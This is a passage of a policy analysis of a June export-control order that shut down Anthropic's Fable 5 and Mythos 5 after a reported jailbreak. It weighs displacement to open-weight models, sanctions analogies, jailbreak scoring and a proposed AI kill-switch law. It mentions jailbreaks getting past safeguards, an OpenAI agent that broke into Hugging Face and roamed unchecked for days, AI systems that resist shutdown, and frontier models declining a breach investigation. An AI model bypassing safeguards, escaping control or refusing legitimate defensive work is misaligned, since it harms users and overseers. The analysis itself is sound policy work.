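For ordinary users, the lost work matters far more than any difference in safety. Suppose a million of their uses are blocked, each of which would have done one cent of expected harm on Fable 5, mostly through hijacked agents and faulty code. Half the uses move to an equally safe model, and a tenth move to an open-weight model that does three cents of expected harm per use. Total expected harm falls from $10,000 to $8,000, but people give up the other 400,000 uses. If each was worth a dollar to them, they lose $400,000 to prevent $2,000 of harm.

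The example also includes 100 attempted attacks, 80 of which move from Fable 5 to the open-weight model. A successful attack does $1 million of damage. With Fable 5's full help, an attack succeeds half the time. The open-weight model has no safeguards to stop the attacker, but it is weaker, so an attack succeeds one time in ten and each attempt does $100,000 of expected harm. The expected harm of an attempt on Fable 5 depends on how often attackers get past its safeguards.

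Finally, security teams use the model 1,000 times to find and repair flaws, and each use prevents $20,000 of harm. Six in ten of these uses move to an alternative that is half as useful.

| Group | Expected harm before | Expected harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 less |
| Attackers, if 5% of attempts get past the safeguards | $2.5 million | $8 million | $5.5 million more |
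| Attackers, if 90% get past | $45 million | $8 million | $37 million less |
| Defenders | $20 million prevented | $6 million prevented | $14 million more |

The order causes a net loss of about $19.5 million if Fable 5's safeguards usually hold, and a net gain of about $23 million if the jailbreak is reliable. It breaks even when the chance of getting past the safeguards is 44%. Without the defenders, the break-even chance would be only 16%.

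The disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak therefore matter even more to the safety argument than to the legal one. Officials believed the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, which is close to the 90% case. Anthropic believed it exposed a handful of minor bugs, which is closer to the 5% case or below it. Someone who accepts the officials' account can agree that GLM-5.2 has poor safeguards and that most attackers would have moved to it, but still think the order reduced harm from attacks because those attackers would have had a much weaker tool. FAR.AI's later test can't establish what Fable 5 was like in June, since Anthropic had added a new classifier by the time FAR.AI published it.

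### Would an attacker have been using Fable 5?

In the 5% case, an attacker does four times as well with the open-weight model, so a competent one would have left Fable 5 before Lutnick wrote his letter. So the order can only improve the tools of attackers who hadn't noticed the open-weight model or hadn't bothered to set it up. These are probably the less skilled attackers. They are also the ones Anthropic would have had the best chance of catching, so it would be a real loss if they moved to a private server.

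When the jailbreak works reliably, skilled attackers have a reason to use Fable 5, and losing access takes away their best option. A restriction is therefore most useful against skilled attackers when safeguards have badly failed. It is most likely to backfire with careless attackers when safeguards are working.

Attackers who switch to another model during a shutdown may not switch back when it ends. Someone who attempts one attack a week would make two or three during an 18-day shutdown and about 50 in the following year. If the shutdown led them to install an open-weight model they would never otherwise have tried, nearly all the extra harm would come after the order ended. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

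### What do defenders lose?

Displacement is harmful when attackers find a good substitute, but it helps when security teams do. In the example, if all 1,000 defensive uses had moved instead of 600, the loss would have fallen from $14 million to $10 million.

This group can use open-weight models as good substitutes because they don't refuse. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American frontier models declined to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

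Both have a point, and which point matters more probably depends on the defender. A software company with good engineers can scan its code, repair it and send the update to every customer, but a hospital may run the vulnerable version for another year. Papadatos is right that a public release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders, but the Hugging Face case is still a reason not to assume that every move to an open-weight model reduces safety.

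Even before the order, Fable 5 sent much cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, so defenders among the general public lost less than Fable 5's abilities would suggest. Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations trying to repair important software. Unless one of them was leaking access, as officials had feared with an earlier Mythos model, switching off Mythos 5 ended a large defensive benefit and prevented hardly any attacks. This makes the order much harder to defend for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, and perhaps explains why Lutnick let approved organisations have Mythos 5 back first.

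UK AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws. If the lead is five months, an 18-day shutdown also takes away about an eighth of that time.

The same order would also achieve less now than it did in June. Suppose the open-weight alternative improves, as it did from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, so that attacks using it succeed four times in ten and it is 80% as useful to defenders as the blocked model. Even with a reliable jailbreak, the order then reduces harm from attackers by only $13 million. Defenders prevent $10.4 million less harm, so the overall gain shrinks from $23 million to about $2.6 million. If American closed models keep improving as well, their lead over open-weight models widens and the gain grows again, so the government would have to check the alternatives before each order.

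### How much displacement is likely?

The evidence in the previous section shows no sign of a large switch from Fable 5 to Chinese models in June. A longer or wider restriction might lead more people to switch, and the best measurements of such switching come from outside AI.

Criminologists have worried for decades that stopping crime in one place only moves it elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as street lighting, locks and cameras. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover. In the 13 studies with enough data to assess the overall effect, when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

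The 26% is the share of observations with any sign of displacement, however small, not a displacement rate. But the review is good evidence that even people determined enough to break the law often don't look for another target. Many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity, and some misuse of AI surely does too, such as when a teenager tries a hacking request because the chatbot is already open. Switching AI models is easier than finding another street to burgle, though, so displacement should usually be higher with AI.

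Age-verification laws are a closer comparison, because the alternative is another website. Many US states now require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site to comply, blocked all visitors in many of these states rather than check their ages, so adults lost access that the laws allowed. Other sites ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that had not. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos, the main site that did not comply, rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

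Dividing the 48% rise in searches for XVideos by the 51% fall for Pornhub doesn't give a displacement rate, because the percentages start from different totals. If people had made 100 searches for each site, Pornhub would have lost 51 and XVideos gained 48, a rate of 94%. If XVideos had started with 50, it would have gained only 24, and the rate would be 47%. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, because somebody who knows a site's address doesn't need to search for it. Still, the study shows both steps of the critics' hypothesis happening together. A provider shut out lawful users, and many people then looked for a site that ignored the rules.

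The third case is better evidence about h1 than about d. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent of promoting prostitution, with heavier penalties for contributing to sex trafficking. In April, days before Trump signed it, the authorities seized Backpage, the biggest site for prostitution advertisements. The US Government Accountability Office (2021), in *Sex Trafficking*, found that the market then split up and some platforms moved abroad. The FBI said victims and traffickers had become much harder to find, because investigators knew Backpage well and it had generally responded to legal requests. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the new criminal provision in only one case.

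The seizure and the law came so close together that nobody can separate their effects, and the office didn't measure whether trafficking went up or down. If many traffickers gave up, society may have gained even though the police could see less. But the case shows that a displaced user can become more dangerous without a better tool, because the new provider doesn't respond to police requests. An open-weight model on a private computer is even harder to investigate, since there may be no provider to ask.

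These figures can't be applied directly to AI models, but they suggest that a displacement rate near 100% would be unusual, as would a rate near zero where an alternative is easy to reach. For ordinary users, displacement probably didn't cancel the June order's safety gain, because Opus 4.8 was in the same app and well-guarded rivals were still available. An order covering every American closed model would remove those choices. If 30% of blocked uses then moved to open-weight models and the rest stopped, displacement would cancel the whole gain if the open-weight models were about 3.3 times as harmful per use as the blocked ones, not counting any losses to defenders.

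## How can access be restricted with less overcompliance and displacement?

A government can reduce overcompliance by changing whatever makes refusal the provider's best option, which may be uncertainty about the law or an inability to tell permitted users from prohibited ones. Most usual remedies address only one of these problems, and several have worked less well than hoped for that reason.

### What each remedy can fix

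Anthropic switched its models off within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Advance notice would have given the company time to build identity checks, and its users time to find a replacement they trusted. Debarre (2024), in *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, describes how the United States gave 30 days' notice of new sanctions on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, so that aid groups and their suppliers could prepare. But attackers can use a notice period too, and 30 days is longer than the June controls lasted, so notice suits dangers that officials understand and expect to continue.

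A published standard reduces uncertainty about the law because every developer can see where the limit is before anyone receives a letter, which isn't possible under the secret framework for voluntary reviews. But evaders can also see how close they can get to the limit, like the sanctioned owner who reduces their stake to 49%.

An order can also restrict what a model does instead of who may use it. The provider can then rely on classifiers it already runs, and everyone keeps access to the rest of the service, so fewer people have a reason to leave. However, an attacker may get around the restriction by presenting an intrusion as routine maintenance.

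General licences help when a broad ban makes companies nervous about lawful business. A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company that makes a mistake. In the earlier example of a million American users, a promise not to penalise Anthropic for relying on location blocks and declarations of nationality would have let the company keep serving the permitted users, but it would also have left 4,000 barred users connected. That is acceptable if most of them are graduate students, but much less acceptable if one works for a foreign intelligence service and the jailbreak is as bad as officials feared.

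A provider that doesn't know who its users are can address this directly by verifying their identities, but verification reduces privacy, shuts out some lawful users, and doesn't show what a verified person intends to do. A provider could reduce the privacy loss and exclusion by offering optional verification before any emergency and promising verified users that they would keep access if the government ordered a restriction. People who don't mind losing the model for a few weeks then wouldn't have to submit identity documents. However, large businesses would be more likely to sign up than small ones, and stolen verified accounts would become valuable.

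A review date makes it less likely that a restriction will stay in place through neglect. Fedora probably kept Syrians out for longer than it had to because nobody had looked at the rule again. An expiry date on a permission can prolong overcompliance, because a company may not bother to return if the permission could soon lapse.

### Aid payments after Resolution 2664

UN asset freezes forbid anyone to provide money or goods to people and groups on a sanctions list. In parts of Yemen and Syria, an aid organisation couldn't run an office without paying taxes to a listed group, so its bank had reason to worry about every transfer. In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which permits the payments and supplies that specified aid organisations need for their work. Those organisations must make reasonable efforts to limit what reaches anyone on the list.

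Debarre reports that money transfer companies in Libya and north-west Syria began to serve aid groups they had refused. In Afghanistan, aid groups moved limited sums from informal hawala brokers back to banks, a rare reported case of displacement being reversed. One organisation in Yemen got its blocked payments released quickly by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance.

The only figures come from the Norwegian Refugee Council. Banks investigated 40% fewer of its payments in the months after the resolution, but by November 2023 the council was reporting a 300% jump in de-risking. If both figures measured the same thing, 100 investigations would have fallen to 60 and then risen to 240, but Debarre doesn't say whether they did. She attributes the jump to outside events and the practices of some correspondent banks. According to the Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023),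 it is also hard to credit an improvement to the resolution alone.

Debarre's evidence comes mostly from interviews with aid organisations that wanted the Security Council to renew the exemption. The Irish government, which had led the negotiations with the United States, paid for the paper. The individual cases are still believable. She found no reported evidence that the exemption had led to aid being diverted to listed groups. This is mildly reassuring, though theft in areas held by armed groups could easily go unreported.

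Many banks avoided taking charities as customers. Some hadn't heard of the exemption or didn't understand it, and others thought the paperwork and possible damage to their reputation outweighed a charity's fees. At first, the exemption covered sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida for only two years, which gave banks less reason to rewrite their policies. The Security Council has since extended it, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF.

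People in finance told the Norwegian Refugee Council that they wanted broad exemptions with the same simple wording everywhere. The EU has partly done this, adding exemptions to 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes and copying the resolution's wording exactly in 31 of them. But one aid organisation told Debarre that an exemption for Somalia, adopted in 2010, had only recently changed how companies behaved. If companies respond that slowly, an emergency order that lasts a few weeks would end before its exemptions changed their behaviour.

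### Why American services stayed out of Iran

In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, the US Treasury issued General Licence D-2 for internet services there, saying it wanted to give Iranians more secure foreign platforms. The previous licence had not been updated for more than eight years, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2022). It covered tools for personal communications, while D-2 covered communication over the internet more generally.

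About four months later, the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, complained that many technology companies had not used the new licence. WhatsApp was an exception, having added support for connecting through a proxy. Treasury published more guidance, and in May 2024 it wrote the licence into its permanent regulations.

The guidance comes close to a safe harbour, at least for cloud companies. Suppose a Canadian firm uses an American cloud service to offer Iranians a VPN. OFAC (2024) expects the cloud company to check the Canadian firm using information it has in the ordinary course of business, but doesn't generally expect it to investigate the Iranian users. If the Canadian firm offered payroll software instead, the cloud company would have to consider whether it was supporting a prohibited export. The rule therefore depends on what the software does, which the provider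 can usually find out.

Even so, many services remained blocked. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) describes tests on ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Google Cloud, GitLab and Docker, a tool for packaging software, refused or dropped connections. Google's Gemini displayed a message that the country was not supported. Jafarbeklou attributes the blocks to overcompliance, but some of these products may fall outside the licence. OFAC's examples include translation and online learning but not general AI assistants, and the engineering software she mentions is even harder to describe as a communication tool. A list of permitted functions can go out of date within a few years, and cautious lawyers will treat anything not on it as forbidden.

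Some blocked users moved to riskier services. Jafarbeklou writes that students rely on unverified services that bypass the blocks but expose their data. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026) examines the unofficial app stores that Iranians use on iPhones. Neither source establishes how many people would have used the original service if it had been available.

Much of the companies' reluctance is financial. An Iranian student brings in almost no revenue, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal don't work in Iran. OFAC allows American banks to process payments for permitted services, but not to debit or credit an Iranian account. So a company could have permission to sell a subscription but no practical way to collect the fee. Before D-2, the Center for Human Rights in Iran had found that perceived risk or expense led companies and their lawyers to avoid services that should have been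 lawful.

They also had reason to doubt that permission would last. In August 2026 the US government suspended five other general licences for Iran, including those for family remittances and academic exchanges. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) reports that OFAC allowed two weeks to wind down existing business. The internet licence wasn't among the five, but the government also exposed foreign companies dealing with Iran's technology sector to secondary sanctions. These measures would have alarmed a company that had spent money on returning to Iran.

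American guidance to banks has had a similar weakness. Officials told banks not to drop charities as a class, but the Charity & Security Network argues that the government never followed this with rules that removed banks' reasons for dropping them. Banks still bore the cost of checking and the risk of a fine. In a later paper that drew on a survey from late 2025, the network concluded that American rules still fell short of a proper risk-based approach.

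Jafarbeklou and Debarre both suggest comfort letters, in which a government tells a particular company that it won't take enforcement action over stated activities. Neither offers evidence that such letters work. The nearest evidence comes from GitHub and Adobe, which restored their full services after receiving licences of their own. But both had applied for those licences because they wanted to keep their customers, so a letter might do much less for a company that is content to stay away.

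### The exemption for listed partners

The best example of a narrower restriction on an AI model is Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic then had to recognise a few institutions instead of checking every employee's nationality. A Canadian engineer on a listed company's security team, for example, could use the model again alongside her colleagues, and her employer was responsible for knowing who she was.

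Mayer Brown notes that the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. They were a sensible group to restore first because they had a strong reason to use the model and officials could vet them individually. But Axios reported only that Lutnick had evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. Organisations that were left out had no published criteria to meet.

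Approved lists favour large firms even if officials are fair. A big bank has a compliance department and contacts in Washington, while three volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of hospitals could depend on may have neither. If the volunteers turn to GLM-5.2 instead, the list has displaced defenders it was supposed to help.

The exemption lost its legal purpose when the controls ended four days later, though Anthropic's own limits on Mythos keep the approach alive.

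### A published control for powerful models

The law firm Mayer Brown has suggested a more open approach using 0Y521, a category in US export regulations that holds items until the government classifies them permanently. Under the firm's suggestion, once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, the Commerce Department could publish a control in that category that applied to every developer.

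Publishing the measure would have helped in June by removing the suspicion that officials were singling out one company and by letting other developers test their models before launch. But the measure would have to be a good one. If Commerce chose a score on a public hacking test, developers could train a model to stay just below it. Keeping the test secret to prevent this would bring back much of the uncertainty that publication was meant to remove.

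A published control also wouldn't identify Anthropic's users or settle whether using a model through an API counts as an export, a question the pending Remote Access Security Act is meant to resolve. Unless Commerce combined the control with a general licence for low-risk uses, most of the June problem would return.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Officials and Anthropic might have argued less in June if they had agreed beforehand on what made a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

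- How much more can the attacker do than with tools that are already widely available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

The question about existing tools is particularly useful because it accounts for displacement. If an open-weight model can already do what the jailbreak unlocks, blocking the closed model denies the attacker very little. The same jailbreak should therefore score lower as open-weight models improve.

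Anthropic would have scored the Amazon technique low on the two questions about what an attacker gains, and officials would have scored it high. The scale would have shown what to test, though it wouldn't have ended the dispute. Researchers could have tried the technique on 50 targets that Opus 4.8 couldn't handle and counted how often Fable 5 succeeded.

A developer has an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own models, so a government would want its own testers or an outside laboratory to do the scoring. It would also have to decide in advance which scores justified which measures. Anthropic's proposal doesn't provide for independent scoring or link scores to government measures. The company promised to respond immediately to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to do devastating damage to power grids, but didn't say when a government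 should order a shutdown.

Anthropic announced the scale on 30 June while still drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It called the scale a work in progress and promised more details soon, so this was the companies' proposal, and officials had not agreed to follow it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband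 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Several parts of the bill would reduce overcompliance. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The department could require a company to suspend particular accounts, and the department's rules could provide for slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. That last measure would keep people with a provider that still monitors them. The company would have to tell users how the order affected them, which matters because Ablove and colleagues found that 88% of the websites blocking Cuba gave visitors no useful explanation.

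The bill's penalties would also give a company less reason to shut out everyone than export fines do, since those can multiply with each barred user who gets through. A company that violated an emergency order would face at most $20 million a day, or $360 million over 18 days, however many users were involved. The department would have to consider good-faith efforts to comply, and minor violations corrected within 30 days wouldn't count.

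The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic had in June, although the bill sets no end date for an order.

The power probably wouldn't have covered the Amazon jailbreak. The bill mostly covers systems that resist shutdown, hide what they are doing or pursue goals their makers didn't intend. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A jailbroken model doesn't clearly fit any of these categories until the damage is done. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not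 released.

The bill is also unclear about which companies it covers. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means the particular model, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June because it had existed for only three days. If it means all of a company's large models, Anthropic would presumably have been covered. The department could update the definition, but Congress would do better to settle the meaning before passing the bill.

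Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who says no law now guarantees that the most powerful models can be shut down. That is a good argument for the bill, though no shutdown power can reach downloaded open-weight models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the power would still depend on companies' cooperation. The bill also would not replace the power Lutnick used, because it amends only the Homeland Security Act, so Commerce could still send the next developer an "is informed" letter.

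### When a blunt order is the right one

Officials who learn that a powerful model's safeguards have failed can't run weeks of tests before they act. A narrow order may miss the dangerous use because nobody yet knows what it is. A complete shutdown is easy to obey and check. It is also easier for the company to switch the model back on later than for a hospital to recover from an attack.

AI systems can also do damage quickly. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes OpenAI's models moving around the internet unchecked for four days. This failure differed from a jailbreak, but a month's notice would be far too long for either.

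Large potential damage can justify a shutdown even if it is unlikely. Suppose officials estimate a 2% chance that a jailbreak will lead to $1 billion of damage over the next three days, and a shutdown would cost users $5 million a day. The expected damage is $20 million and a three-day shutdown would cost $15 million, so they should order it if attackers have no good alternative. If tests then lower the estimate to 0.2%, the expected damage over another three days falls to $2 million, and another three-day shutdown would not be worthwhile.

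This argument for speed weakens with each day officials have available to investigate. Reddie warns that no useful model can be impossible to jailbreak. If officials kept a model offline until nobody could bypass its safeguards, they would therefore never restore access. Reddie recommends combining safeguards, monitoring and vetting of users.

### The 12 June order, rewritten

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Lutnick could have required a licence for foreign users of Fable 5 immediately but attached a general licence that began on Monday evening. He would have needed no new evidence or legal powers, assuming that his existing powers covered API use. Anthropic would still have switched Fable 5 off for everyone over the weekend. From Monday evening it could have served everyone again, provided that it sent all programming and security requests to Opus 4.8.

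This filter would be much cruder than the one Amazon's researchers bypassed, because it would detect any sign of programming instead of separating harmful security work from harmless. Anthropic had taken the same approach to biology at launch. Still, the programming filter might have taken longer than a weekend to build, and Fable 5 would then have stayed off until the filter worked.

| Change to the order | What it would have preserved | What it would have risked |
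|---|---|---|
| Keep Mythos 5 running for listed organisations and their foreign staff | Two weeks of repairs to important software | A listed organisation leaking access |
| Allow Fable 5 from Monday, without programming or security work | Writing, research and office work in every country | Attackers disguising their requests |
| Promise no penalty if Anthropic runs the filter, keeps records and closes accounts that officials identify | Anthropic's willingness to serve doubtful users | Less effort to catch anything beyond the agreed steps |
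| Publish the test that Fable 5 must pass to return fully | A clear target for Anthropic and its rivals | Developers preparing for the test instead of the danger |
| End the order on 26 June unless Lutnick renews it with written reasons | Customers' ability to plan | Anthropic waiting for the deadline instead of fixing the flaw |

Officials could have left any organisation they suspected of leaking access off the list. The rewritten order would still have hurt programmers, including Americans whom the licence requirement didn't cover. But most of these programmers could have used Opus 4.8 in the same app. A Canadian accountant would have lost Fable 5 only for the weekend.

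The earlier example of attackers and defenders allows a rough comparison. In the case that most favours the original order, 90 of 100 attempted attacks get past Fable 5's safeguards. If the new filter stops 80% of those 90 after the weekend, the 18 that still get Fable 5's full help do $9 million of expected harm, and the blocked attackers who move to the open-weight model do about $5.8 million. The total is $14.8 million, compared with $8 million under the complete shutdown.

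Defenders prevent $17.2 million of harm under the rewritten order, instead of $6 million, if listed organisations do 80% of defensive work and keep Mythos 5. That $11.2 million gain outweighs the extra $6.8 million of harm attackers cause, so total harm is $4.4 million lower. It stays lower as long as the filter stops at least 68% of the attacks that would otherwise get through.

If each successful attack does $10 million of damage instead of $1 million, and the value of defensive work stays the same, the filter has to stop about 95% of attacks. Nobody could have known on that Friday evening whether a new filter would stop that many, or how much damage an attack might do. The weekend shutdown would have given testers three days to find out. If the filter had failed, Lutnick could have delayed the general licence and kept Fable 5 off while letting the listed defenders keep Mythos 5.
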